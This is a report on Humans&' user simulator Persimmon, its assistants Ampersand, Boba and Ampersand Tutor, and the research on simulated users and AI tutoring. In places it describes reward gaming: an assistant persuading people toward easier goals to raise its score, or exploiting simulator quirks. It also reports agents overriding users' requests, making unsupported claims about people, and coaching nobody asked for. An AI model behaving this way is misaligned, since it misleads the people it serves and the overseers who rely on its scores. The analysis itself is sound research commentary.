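Groups make excessive agreement worse. Suppose a plan is bad, and each of six real colleagues would object to it with a probability of 30%. At least one objects 88% of the time. If simulated colleagues object only 10% of the time, the figure is 47%, so the simulated team accepts a bad plan in more than half of cases, compared with 12% for the real team. (Real colleagues influence one another, so the true numbers would differ, but the error still grows with the size of the group.)

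### Does a more realistic simulator produce a better assistant?

Most of the research does not address whether people will prefer an assistant trained on a more realistic simulator. *HumanLM* and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* compare simulators with people, and *Flipping the Dialogue* shows that a realistic simulator is a harder test for an assistant.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tested how the choice of simulator affects the assistant trained with it. The researchers trained copies of one assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user, and another had been trained further on real users' messages from WildChat. In a study, 283 people then compared the resulting assistants.

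The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of its comparisons with the original, not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58% against the original and 57% against the one trained with the role-playing model. Giving the role-playing model a persona helped, but the results were still worse than with the more realistic simulator.

This is the best evidence in favour of Persimmon. People noticed the effect of training only when the simulated users were realistic. The gain is modest, though, since people still preferred the original assistant in 42% of comparisons. It was also measured in conversations between one person and one assistant, so it is weak evidence about a team of six working over three months.

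In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues used a role-playing model as the simulated user, and real people were still more satisfied with the resulting assistant and finished sooner. Both results can be right. CollabLLM started from a weak model that seldom asked questions, and even a crude simulated user can teach it to ask more. Its reward also included whether the finished document or program was right, which doesn't depend on how generous the simulated user is. Realism may matter more once an assistant has learned basic habits such as asking questions.

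Humans& is well placed to test whether a simulator that imitates users better also trains a better assistant. It has one simulator that scored 18% on its Turing test and another, Persimmon Ultra, that scored 48%. It could train a copy of the same assistant with each and let real users compare the two without knowing which is which. If users preferred the copy trained with Persimmon Ultra, the Turing test would be measuring something useful. If they had no preference, the better imitation would not have improved the assistant.

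### Imitating people in general and one person in particular

A group assistant has to predict how particular people will act, which takes more than a model of a typical user. For example, it has to predict that Lena will resist a larger budget and that Omar won't say so when he is unhappy. Digital twins, which are models of named individuals, test how well language models can do this.

Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University ran 19 studies for *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025). They built each digital twin from a real person's answers to hundreds of questions, then put new questions to both. The twins were about 75% accurate, but models given only a person's demographic details, such as age and sex, were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2.

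The two numbers are compatible. If most people rate a product 4 out of 5, a twin that always answers 4 will be close for nearly everyone but can't identify the person who hates the product. A correlation of 0.2 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variance in people's answers (0.2 squared).

The detailed personal information helped a little, raising the correlation but not the accuracy. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, so a company that trained an assistant on such twins would risk serving those people best. A year later, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* on a study in which digital twins still did not replicate the views of the people they were modeled on.

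Persimmon may not need that kind of accuracy. An assistant can learn to find out what each person wants by training with simulated people who are varied and believable, even if none of them, including Lena, matches a real person. The twins' failure matters more if a developer uses a simulator to predict what a particular colleague thinks and lets the assistant act on the prediction instead of asking the colleague.

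### A model made to pass as human

The same qualities make a user simulator useful to scammers. Someone could use it to write fake reviews, fill in paid surveys, pose as a crowd of voters, or keep hundreds of victims talking until one sends money. Ordinary assistants can already do much of this, but their tidy, polite style sometimes gives them away, and a simulator like Persimmon is trained to avoid that style.

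It could also contaminate the data used to train and check later simulators. If simulated users fill survey panels and chat logs, some of the "human" data researchers collect there will come from earlier simulators.

Safety filters have limited effect because they usually look for harmful text, and most of these messages are harmless when read alone. A tenant or a fraudster might open with "Hi, is the flat still available?" A filter could block a message that explicitly asks for someone's bank details, but a criminal can write that message by hand and use the model for the other fifty. There are no public figures on how well Persimmon's filters prevent this kind of use.

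Controlling access is likely to work better. A developer that offers a simulator only through an API can check who its customers are, limit how much they generate and look for patterns of misuse, such as one account holding thousands of conversations with strangers. None of this is possible once the weights are public, as they are for UserLM-8b, which Microsoft released for research. A determined swindler therefore already has a free, weaker alternative. The added danger from Persimmon depends on how much better it is than UserLM-8b at fooling people, so a high score in the Turing test is a reason for concern.

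## Ampersand, a model trained on simulated people over simulated months

Humans& trained its assistant, Ampersand v0.1, using Persimmon, its model that imitates users. Persimmon writes the simulated people's messages, and Ampersand decides how to help them. The conversations cover simulated months, so training can take account of results that arrive long after a reply. The company released Ampersand v0.1 on 20 October 2026.

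### The starting model

Humans& built Ampersand on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, instead of pretraining its own. GLM-5.3 could already follow instructions and use software, but it also had a chatbot's habit of replying to every message, which is a nuisance in a group chat. The habit comes from training mostly on conversations in which every message from the user gets a reply.

Z.ai lists GLM-5.3 as a mixture-of-experts model. Part of such a model is divided into many smaller networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model needs far less computation than its size suggests. GLM-5.3 also uses sparse attention, so it draws on only a selection of the earlier tokens when it generates the next one. Both features reduce the computation needed for long conversations, and Ampersand's training requires a great many of them.

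### How a simulated project runs

One complete run of a simulation is called an episode. Suppose six simulated colleagues have ten weeks to write a grant application. An episode might go like this:

1. A program gives each colleague a job, a personality and some goals. Lena wants to finish the budget before her holiday, and Omar wants to lead a section for the first time. Ampersand can't see these descriptions.
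2. On the first Monday, Persimmon writes a message in which Omar offers to draft the introduction. The other colleagues and Ampersand can respond.
3. When the conversation dies down, the program moves the clock to the next event, which could be that afternoon or four days later.
4. Circumstances change. Lena falls ill, or the funder brings the deadline forward, and Ampersand has to use what it learned weeks earlier.
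5. After ten simulated weeks, the program checks which goals the colleagues reached and calculates a score.

Moving the clock forward makes the training practical, because the simulation can skip nights and weekends. If the group writes 20 messages on each of 50 working days, the episode has 1,000 messages. At 40 tokens each, that is 40,000 tokens, which a computer can produce quickly.

Ampersand must decide whether to respond to each of the project's 1,000 messages, so eight attempts at the same project require 8,000 decisions. When a developer teaches a model to multiply, eight attempts take only eight short answers.

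### What earns the reward

Humans& tests Ampersand by counting the goals that simulated people reach, and presumably bases the training reward on the same idea. Other developers also have to invent rewards for work with no answer key. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes how a company trained GLM-5.3 Flash, a related model, to write documents such as legal chronologies and reports on possible investments. No simple program can check these documents, so the company argues that a developer has to shape the reward for each task. The resulting model scored an average of 4.1 points higher than GLM-5.3 Flash across six benchmarks.

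A judge can read an investment report as soon as the model has finished it, but several simulated weeks may pass before it is clear whether a suggestion from Ampersand was useful.

Rewarding the assistant for goals people reach is also difficult because people change their minds. Someone who wanted to learn Spanish in January may have lost interest by March. A reward that still counts the January goal encourages the assistant to keep pushing. If the reward counts whatever the person wants at the end, the assistant can score better by talking people into easier goals. If each goal reached earns 10 points, a simulated runner with a 20% chance of finishing a marathon earns the assistant 2 points on average. Persuading that runner to attempt five kilometres instead, with a 90% chance of success, raises the average to 9.

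One way to avoid this is to let people drop or change a goal freely, but give no credit for a replacement the assistant proposed. That removes the incentive to suggest easy goals, but it also removes the credit when an easier goal was good advice.

### Why late rewards are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards that follow a decision and gives less weight to the later ones. The sum is the discounted return:

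return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward on the day of the decision, *r*₁ the reward a day later, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today.

On the first day of the grant application, Ampersand could ask Omar the awkward question of whether he has time to lead a section. The question annoys him, which loses 1 point, but 50 working days later it prevents a crisis worth 10 points. Ampersand could instead compliment his plan, which gains 1 point immediately and has no later effect.

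With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, the question is worth

−1 + 0.95⁵⁰ × 10 = −0.23

and training favours the compliment. With 0.99, the question is worth 5.05, so training favours the question. The two choices are equal at about 0.968.

A developer could avoid the problem by setting the factor to 1, so that later rewards count in full. The disadvantage is that later luck then counts in full too. Suppose that each day's reward also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to the decision:

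| Discount factor per day | Return from the question | Return from the compliment | Standard deviation from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | −0.23 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Lowering the discount factor from 1 to 0.99 reduces the luck by a fifth but halves the difference between the two choices, so it does more harm than good for this question. It would help with a message about where to have lunch, whose effects are over by the afternoon. No single discount factor is ideal for an assistant that handles both kinds of message.

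The unit of time matters as well. If the developer applies a factor of 0.99 to every message instead of every day, the 10 points, which arrive 1,000 messages later, count for only 0.0004. A factor of 0.9995 per message has about the same effect as 0.99 per day.

Even with the right factor, the training program has to determine which decisions affected the score. If a well-timed reminder on day 12 saves the application, the simplest method makes every decision in that episode more likely, including the bad ones. These errors cancel out over many episodes, because an irrelevant message turns up about as often in failed projects as in successful ones. But if the reminder raises the final score by 1 point, and scores have a standard deviation of 10, it takes about 800 episodes with the reminder and 800 without it before the difference is twice its standard error.

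Unlike in real life, the program can save the project on day 12 and continue it twice, once with the reminder and once without. Both versions have the same people and the same history, which cancels out much of the luck. If this lowers the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions from 14 to 6, then 144 pairs are enough, which means 288 runs instead of 1,600. Each run also covers only the weeks after day 12.

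A developer can also award points for progress, and the safe method is to reward the *change* in progress. If the application is 30% complete after two weeks, then 50%, then 40% because someone deletes a bad section, and finally 100%, the assistant earns 30, 20, −10 and 60 points. The points add up to 100 on any route to a finished application, so the assistant gains nothing by breaking the work into tiny steps or by having people redo it. If the developer instead gave a point whenever someone reported progress, the assistant would learn to ask for progress reports.

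### When to speak in a group

Developers who use Ampersand give it two tools, which are functions in their software that the model can call. One posts the model's message in the chat, and the other lets the model stay quiet by posting nothing.

Without the second tool, a model with nothing useful to contribute still has to write something, and even "I have nothing to add" interrupts people. Because silence is an action, training can also reward it. If a simulated group does better when Ampersand stays out of an argument, training can make the model more likely to stay quiet in similar situations.

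Whether a message is worth sending depends on how many people will read it. Suppose a message has a 60% chance of being worth 5 points to one person, and costs every other reader 1 point of attention. For a chat with *n* people, not counting the assistant,

expected value of sending = 0.6 × 5 − 1 × (*n* − 1) = 4 − *n*

In a private chat, the message has an expected value of 3 points. In a group of six, the expected benefit is still 3, but the other five readers lose 5 points in total, so the net value is −2 and Ampersand should stay quiet. Even if the message were certain to be useful to that one person, the net value would only rise to 0.

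The message becomes worthwhile if it might help more people. If two of the six each have a 60% chance of gaining 5 points, the expected benefit is 6 and the other four lose 4, for a total of 2. Ampersand could also send the original message privately to the one person who needs it, which is worth 3 however large the group is. (The drawback is that a colleague with the same question next week won't have seen the answer.)

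To learn this, Ampersand needs simulated people who mind being interrupted. As the research on the simulation gap found, simulated users tend to be too patient. If real readers lose 1 point but simulated ones lose only 0.4, the results are quite different:

| People in the chat | Value with real readers | Value with patient simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | −2 | 1 |
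| 8 | −4 | 0.2 |

The simulation is accurate in a private chat, where a message can't annoy anyone else, but wrong in a group. A model trained on these patient simulated readers would still speak in a group of eight, when it should stop at groups of three.

The demand on people's attention may not even be the main drawback. Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, gave teams of three about 18 minutes to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. In 16 of the 33 teams, one member was an AI playing a fellow student. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI talked more than anyone else in every team it joined and contributed the least new information. The two students working with it responded to each other less than students in the all-human teams did, and felt a weaker sense of belonging and status.

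This harms relationships within a group, and the number of seconds people spend reading doesn't measure that harm. When the AI answers a question, a colleague loses the chance to answer it. The experiment was small and used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap and fairly old model, in a single short session. But SmarterArticles notes that the effect was present from the start, so a group assistant may not have months to learn restraint.

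*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that groups did better with one shared agent than with a separate agent for each member. This held in all four of the simulated environments tested, with tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. With separate agents, some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. The paper tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, not Ampersand, and its users were simulated too. Still, the result supports the choice of a single assistant for the whole group.

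Paliskara and colleagues also found that preventing agents from placing an order before reading their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the same agents did. A developer could restrain Ampersand with a similarly simple rule, such as a limit of three unprompted messages a day. The rule would be crude, but it would work even if training had made the model send too many messages.

### Results against Claude Fable

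Humans& compared Ampersand with Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading general-purpose model, and other models in simulations spanning several months. It counted how many of their goals the simulated people reached with each model. The company bases its case for Ampersand on these simulations. On a separate test called Teamwork, Ampersand scored below Fable.

People reach many of their goals without help, so measuring an assistant's benefit requires comparing how many they reach with it and without it. If simulated people reach 50% of their goals alone, 55% with one model and 60% with another, the second model provides twice the benefit of the first, although their scores look similar.

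GLM-5.3 is the most useful competitor for judging the training, because Ampersand differs from it only in what Humans& did. Fable differs from Ampersand in size, pretraining and much else, so a gap between their results could have many causes. A fair comparison also requires giving every model the same two tools and a clear explanation of when to stay quiet, because only Ampersand has practised with them.

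GLM-5.3's score would also help explain the Teamwork result, which could mean two things. If, for example, Ampersand scored 55 and Fable 60, a GLM-5.3 score of 50 would mean that the training had improved teamwork without making up for a weaker starting model. A GLM-5.3 score of 60 would mean that the training had made teamwork worse. Improving but still trailing Fable would be unsurprising for a small company, but a decline would be a serious problem for one that promises to help people work together.

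Specialised training can help a cheaper model outperform Claude Fable 5 on particular tasks. Paper Instruments reports that its model outscored Fable on the company's internal suite of office tasks, at 13 cents per task compared with $8.19. That matters to a customer whose work resembles those tasks, but the company chose them and trained its model for the same kind of work. The months-long simulations are limited as evidence for Ampersand for the same reason. To its credit, the company also published a test its model lost.

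### Coaching that nobody asked for

Humans& also disclosed that Ampersand sometimes coaches people who don't want to be coached. A person who mentions skipping the gym may want sympathy, or may just be explaining why they are home early, and a plan for getting back on track would irritate them.

A reward for reaching goals could easily produce this behaviour. Suppose a goal is worth 10 points and a reminder raises the chance of reaching it by 2 percentage points, so it adds 0.2 points on average. If a simulated person loses 0.1 points through irritation, training rewards the reminder. If a real person would lose 0.5, the model would be trained to send reminders that do more harm than good.

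Real people can also grow more irritated over time in a way that a simulator may miss. They mute the chat, stop mentioning their plans or move the conversation elsewhere. In a group, other people also see the coaching, so a reminder about an overdue report can embarrass someone in front of their manager.

A developer could subtract more points for unsolicited advice, but too large a penalty would teach the assistant to keep quiet when someone is about to miss a deadline. The developer could instead have the assistant ask each person once how much prompting they want and remember the answer. This would suit a product that is supposed to remember people, and it would replace a guess about what irritates them with their own preference.

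### Has Ampersand learned about people or about Persimmon?

The most serious doubt about the months-long simulations is that the simulated people in the test may closely resemble those in the training. If Persimmon plays everyone in both, they will tend to behave the same way even with new names, jobs and goals. Ampersand may have learned, for example, that simulated people give in after the second reminder, or always finish a task once they have said they will.

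The following scores are invented, but they show how much this could matter:

| Who plays the people | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable | Ampersand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persimmon | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| A different simulator | 50% | 60% | 56% |

Training raises Ampersand's score by 20 points with Persimmon but by only 6 with the other simulator, so 14 points of the gain come from behavior specific to Persimmon. Switching simulators also moves Ampersand from 10 points ahead of Fable to 4 points behind it. Ampersand trailed Fable in the real Teamwork result too, which fits this explanation but could also mean that Teamwork measures a different skill.

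The release dates add to the doubt, because Ampersand came out a month before Persimmon Pro and Persimmon Ultra. Unless Humans& already had a better version it hadn't released, it trained Ampersand with something like the first Persimmon, which the company's own judge could usually distinguish from a person.

Imitating people's messages is also not enough for this kind of training, because a simulation that lasts months has to simulate what people *do* between messages. "Ok, I'll go for a run tomorrow" is a realistic message, but it doesn't determine whether the person goes. If simulated people follow through too often, Ampersand will learn that getting a promise is as good as helping someone keep it. A judge that reads only the messages couldn't detect the error, since every message might be realistic.

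Without simulation, every experiment would take months, and lessons from simulated users have carried over to real ones before, as they did with CollabLLM. These are fair reasons not to dismiss simulation entirely. But CollabLLM looked only a few turns ahead, which gave errors in the simulator little time to build up, and its researchers then tested it on real people.

Humans& could reduce the doubt without waiting months by running the same test with someone else's simulator. That simulator should be built differently, because if both produced users who were too polite, their results would agree but be wrong. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that simulating users is a fundamentally different problem from training an assistant. He recommends using models that have only been pretrained, since they have learned from the writing of hundreds of millions of different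 people. Such a simulator would probably make different mistakes from Persimmon's.

Paliskara and colleagues have released three of their environments as a public benchmark, MAMUBench, which Humans& did not help design. Ampersand could be tested on it as the single agent that serves everyone. A group food order is far too short to test Ampersand's long-term judgment, but it would show whether the model respects everyone's requests when another team has written the simulated users.

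Researchers could also test Ampersand with real groups, even before anyone has used it for months. With every member's permission, they could take old group chats, stop each one at 200 points, and record whether Ampersand would have sent a message and what it would have written. The members could then mark which messages they would have welcomed. This would measure unwanted coaching directly from real people's judgments, though it wouldn't show how the projects would have turned out.

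## Boba and Ampersand Tutor: a group-chat assistant and a tutor

In the last ten days of October 2026, Humans& released Boba, an assistant that people text, and Ampersand Tutor, which helps students learn. Both are based on Ampersand. Boba is the closest the company has come to the group assistant it promised in January.

### Planning a weekend with Boba

People can text Boba privately or add it to a group chat. It sends reminders and calendar invitations, handles email, does research on the web, and makes bookings once someone has approved them.

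Suppose Maya, Tom and Ruth want to rent a house for their father's 70th birthday. Maya adds Boba to the chat the three of them already use, and the planning might go like this:

1. Maya asks for houses within two hours' drive. Boba searches the web and posts three of them.
2. Tom tells his sisters that their father's knee couldn't cope with the steps at the second house. He isn't talking to Boba, but Boba should drop that house.
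3. They settle on a weekend in May, and Boba sends the calendar invitations.
4. Boba emails the owner of the first house to ask whether it has a bedroom on the ground floor.
5. The owner says yes. Boba proposes a booking for $900, and Maya approves it.
6. In late April, Boba reminds Tom about the cake he promised to order.

Any assistant with web access could do the search. Handling Tom's remark and his cake is harder, because Boba has to pick up information that nobody addressed to it and remember weeks later who promised what.

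The approval step prevents Boba from spending money on its own, but Maya's approval also commits Tom and Ruth to $300 each. If Ruth has been at work all day, she may find out about the booking from the calendar invitation. One person's approval is enough for a $40 restaurant deposit, but renting a house for the weekend probably needs approval from all three.

People also check less carefully as they come to trust an assistant. Say Boba gets the dates wrong in one booking out of 20, and Maya notices 80% of these mistakes. Then 1% of bookings go through with the wrong dates. If months of correct proposals make her careless and she notices only 30%, the figure rises to 3.5%.

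### Consent from people who didn't add Boba

Boba's privacy terms allow Humans& to use people's messages to improve Boba. Maya chose to use it, so she had the chance to read the terms, but Tom and Ruth just found it in the family chat one afternoon.

The other members can object, leave the chat or carry on. Leaving the family chat is a much bigger sacrifice than declining to install an app, and objecting means spoiling Maya's plan, so their silence is weak evidence that they agree. In a chat of six where each of the other five has a 10% chance of minding, the chance that at least one of them minds is 41%.

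Their father isn't in the chat. His children discuss his knee, his age and where he will be on a certain weekend, and he can't object because the party is a surprise.

Boba also has to process every message, including those meant only for other people, to judge when to speak. A rival called Tidy responds only when someone mentions it, but it still has access to the messages in between, according to its launch notice, *Share personal assistant w/ friends in iMessage group chats*. To protect privacy, an assistant could receive only the messages that mention it, but it would then miss Tom's remark about the steps and might book the wrong house.

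Humans& has a particular reason to want these messages: real group conversations are hard to get and would help it train simulators like Persimmon. If Ruth later asks the company to delete her messages, it can erase its stored copies but can't easily remove their effect from a model it has already trained.

The terms of rival services are hard to compare. Wabi, another group assistant, may send requests and data from linked accounts to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*. Wabi says its agreements prohibit those companies from training on the data, but a user would still have to check what Wabi itself may do with it.

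Convos takes a different approach. *Convos Wants to Be the First Messaging App* (Ngugi, 2026) describes it as encrypted messaging with AI agents inside group chats. People can join without giving a phone number or email address. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers, but an agent has to read messages to help with them, so whoever runs the agent may see them too.

It would be fairer if Boba introduced itself when someone adds it to a group chat, explained in a sentence or two what happens to the messages, and left training off until every member had agreed. Humans& would get much less data that way. Training only on messages from the members who agree is a poor compromise, because a reply like "yes, but not the one with the steps" makes little sense without the message before it.

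### Rivals with more users

Boba avoids one problem with the January plan, because Maya can add it to a chat without the others switching to a new app. But this is also why their consent is so weak. In Wabi, by contrast, users invite people into a new conversation, so everyone there has at least chosen to join.

| Assistant | Who shares it | What it works with | Price or reach |
|---|---|---|---|
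| Boba | One person or a group | Texts, email, calendar invitations, the web | No public user numbers |
| Wabi | A group | Its own chats, plus linked email, calendars and bank accounts | Free for now |
| Tidy | A group | iMessage chats | $10 a month for unlimited groups |
| Grok Team Bots | A team | xAI's app and Slack | – |
| Muse | Mainly one person; also businesses | For businesses, their conversations with customers | Over 10 million accounts in the US and Canada |
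| Dots | One person | Whatever accounts the user connects | Included in subscriptions from $20 a month |

The figure for Muse, Meta's personal agent, comes from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse reached it in a month and a half. OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Dots can browse, send email and buy things without being asked.

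Muse and Dots have far more potential users than Boba, but they are personal agents that serve one person at a time. If Maya, Tom and Ruth each had one, the three agents would have to negotiate a weekend, or each sibling would have to relay messages between an agent and the family. Paliskara and colleagues found that simulated groups did better with one shared agent than with one each, which favours shared agents like Boba, Wabi and Grok Team Bots. xAI's Slack agent is the closest to what Humans& proposed for offices. According to Digital Matters, teams can also use it in xAI's own app.

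These companies have published little about memory that would allow a direct comparison, but *What Meta's business AI learns from a conversation* (Reynar, 2026) suggests what to compare. Meta's agent learns from a business's conversations so that it can answer customers better, but if a customer changes an order, the people who fill it also need to find out. Reynar has a reason to stress this, since he was writing on the blog of this+that, which sells software for passing on such changes. Boba similarly has to let Tom know when Ruth changes the date while he is asleep.

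Price may not be much of an obstacle for any of them yet. Wabi hasn't settled on a business model, and Instinct, an assistant people text or message on WhatsApp, was also free in September. Instinct had raised $250 million in August, according to BriefTea's *New AI app Instinct handles life admin by texting a phone number*. Boba therefore has to compete with well-funded companies that are willing to lose money on each user.

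An assistant that people text also depends on whoever runs the messaging service. In June 2026, Poke became the first outside AI agent officially available in Apple's Messages app, AppleInsider (2026) reported. It gained access through a service Apple built for companies to talk to their customers. Apple could add its own assistant to group chats or change the rules for other companies' assistants.

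### How Boba compares with the January plan

Several people can use Boba together in one chat, which was the simplest promise in the January plan. There are no published results from real groups on the plan's other promises, such as memory and long-term goals. Boba had been available for only six weeks by early December, so nobody could yet have used it throughout a typical three-month work project.

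Boba is more modest than the AI Humans& talked about in January, which would coordinate the work of a team. It handles reminders, invitations and bookings, as most personal assistants do, and a family can judge the results without caring how the company trained the model. Starting with these tasks is sensible because a mistake about a birthday cake does less harm than a mistake about a company's budget, but the tasks hardly require the skills that are supposed to set Ampersand apart.

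Humans& could run a fairly simple test of whether training Boba in when to speak helps users. It could give some groups Boba as it is and others a version that speaks only when someone mentions it. After two months, it could compare how many plans went ahead and how many groups had muted or removed the assistant. If the quieter version did just as well, the training would not have helped users.

### How TutorMoments tests a tutor

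There is more evidence for Ampersand Tutor, from a public benchmark. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, introduced the benchmark in August in *TutorMoments* (2026). The accompanying paper, *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, starts from the concern that assistants trained to be helpful do too much of a student's thinking.

Suppose a student adds 3/4 and 1/8 and gets 4/12. A good tutor might ask how many eighths make 3/4. Teachers call this scaffolding, temporary support that makes a problem more accessible. A tutor who says "change 3/4 to 6/8 and add 1/8" has over-scaffolded, because the student has little left to work out. If the student answers 7/8 straight away, the tutor should instead push for rigor by asking why the denominators have to match or by setting a harder sum.

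The benchmark tests whether a model picks the right one of these at the right time:

1. Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real online lessons with American children aged about 7 to 13. They marked the moments when the tutor should have chosen between giving support and demanding more.
2. Several teachers labelled each moment, and the majority decided what it called for.
3. A program stops the transcript at that moment and gives the lesson so far to the AI tutor, which takes over. The AI tutor writes three messages, and a second language model, playing the student, writes two replies.
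4. An LLM judge describes what the AI tutor did and classifies it as scaffolding, a push for rigor, or both, and checks for over-scaffolding.

The AI tutor succeeds if it does what the moment called for without over-scaffolding. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, the public leaderboard, uses 520 moments, half of each kind, and ranks models by

overall score = (success rate when support was right + success rate when rigor was right) ÷ 2

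Zhang and colleagues knew about the gap between simulated and real students. They gave the simulated student the rest of the real lesson so that it would keep making the real child's mistakes, but in early trials it still learned unnaturally well. The judge therefore scores only the tutor's behaviour, not whether the student learned.

### The scores with and without instructions

Each model is tested with two prompts. The plain one tells it to use everything it knows about great tutoring. The other describes what the test assesses, including when to support, when to push and the danger of doing too much.

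| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt describing the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 0.158 | 0.652 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.412 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.475 | 0.804 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.500 | – |
| Ampersand Tutor | 0.754 | 0.919 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.926 |

The first three rows are averages of the two success rates that Zhang and colleagues published for older models. The human tutors in the transcripts averaged 0.32, but the teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, so the score doesn't mean that software teaches better than people do.

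With the plain prompt, Ampersand Tutor did the right thing in about 132 more of the 520 moments than GLM-5.3, the model Humans& started from. That difference is far too large to be chance. With the detailed prompt, Ampersand Tutor trailed GPT-6 Astra by 0.007, or about four moments. The standard error of that difference is about 0.017, so the two are effectively tied.

The narrowing shows that a paragraph of instructions can achieve much of what the training did. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.433 from the detailed prompt and GPT 5.5 gained 0.494, while Ampersand Tutor gained only 0.165. General models can evidently hold back, but only when told to, while Humans& has trained Ampersand Tutor to do so by default.

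How much that matters depends on who writes the prompt. A 12-year-old who types "help with q4" into a general chatbot won't explain the difference between support and over-scaffolding, so a model that already behaves well has an advantage there. A company that sells a tutoring app writes the instructions once for all its students, so it can choose GPT-6 Astra and get the same score.

The published comparison omits the most useful number, GLM-5.3's score with the detailed prompt. If that score were 0.70, the training would have added about 0.22 over instructions alone, but if it were 0.90, the gain would be only about 0.02 and the main benefit would be not having to include a paragraph of instructions.

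### What a high score can hide

The judge is much better at recognising support than rigor. In lessons by human tutors, it found 90% of the cases in which teachers said the tutor had scaffolded, but only 55% of those in which they said the tutor had pushed for rigor. A tutor may therefore get no credit for challenging students subtly, and is safer asking an obvious question such as "How did you get that?"

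With the detailed prompt, most models asked students to justify an answer between 2.8 and 5.1 times as often as the human tutors did. Ai2 noted that the humans used a wider range of methods and were much more likely to let the student work alone. Asking for a justification is good teaching, but a child who has to give one after every sum in a 54-minute lesson will get fed up. The benchmark can't measure this because it ends after three of the tutor's messages.

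A tutor can also score well without telling the two kinds of moment apart. The rules let it both support and push within its three messages, so doing a little of each every time would earn full marks as long as it never over-scaffolded. Zhang and colleagues added a second measure to catch this, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often a tutor makes each kind of move in the two situations:

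divergence = sum over moves of (share when support is right) × ln(share when support is right ÷ share when rigor is right)

Take a tutor with only two moves, hints and requests for an explanation. If it uses hints 70% of the time when support is right and 40% of the time when rigor is right, the divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.18

A tutor that behaves the same way in both situations has a divergence of 0. In the paper, the detailed prompt doubled Claude Opus 4.8's overall score, mostly by making it push harder in every situation, and its divergence stayed at about 0.18, close to the human tutors' figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower overall, but its divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.31, so it had become better at judging when to push. For Ampersand Tutor, a high divergence would be more convincing than a 0.01 gain in overall score.

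The paper's second author is an Alexis Ross at MIT, almost certainly the same Alexis Ross who paused a doctorate there to join Humans&. This is not improper, and the benchmark has 12 other authors, but it would mean that someone at the company knew in detail what the judge scores highly. Ai2 has also published the transcripts and the code, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results in post-training. That would raise a model's score partly by teaching it to produce what this particular judge favors. Testing on new lessons with a different judge would reduce this problem.

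### Trials of AI tutors with real students

In 2026, three randomized trials of AI tutors found very different effects on how much students learned, but none of them tested Ampersand Tutor.

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, June | Eight weeks of teacher-led use in Sierra Leone | Mathematics scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, August | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
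| Liu and colleagues, October | Courses by 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

The gain in Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026) would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, which Google DeepMind equates to more than a year of typical progress. The stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap within each class. The loss that Liu and colleagues found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (2026) would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile of students in other sections of the same course.

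Over-helping is one possible reason for a result like Liu's. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier trial in high-school mathematics, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better in practice sessions but worse once they no longer had it. Giving the chatbot instructions written by teachers reduced the harm. Hamsa Bastani has since worked on a tutor that copies the methods of good human instructors, and *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reports that this can improve learning. If over-helping is the main problem, Ampersand Tutor's high score with the plain prompt is a good sign.

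The Tennessee trial points to a problem that better judgment wouldn't solve. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor attached, and the students seldom used the tutor. A trial like this measures the effect of having access:

average effect of access = share of students who use the tutor × effect on those who do

If one student in ten uses a tutor that raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the average gain across all students is 0.03, which is almost impossible to detect. Doubling the tutor's effect would raise the average gain to only 0.06.

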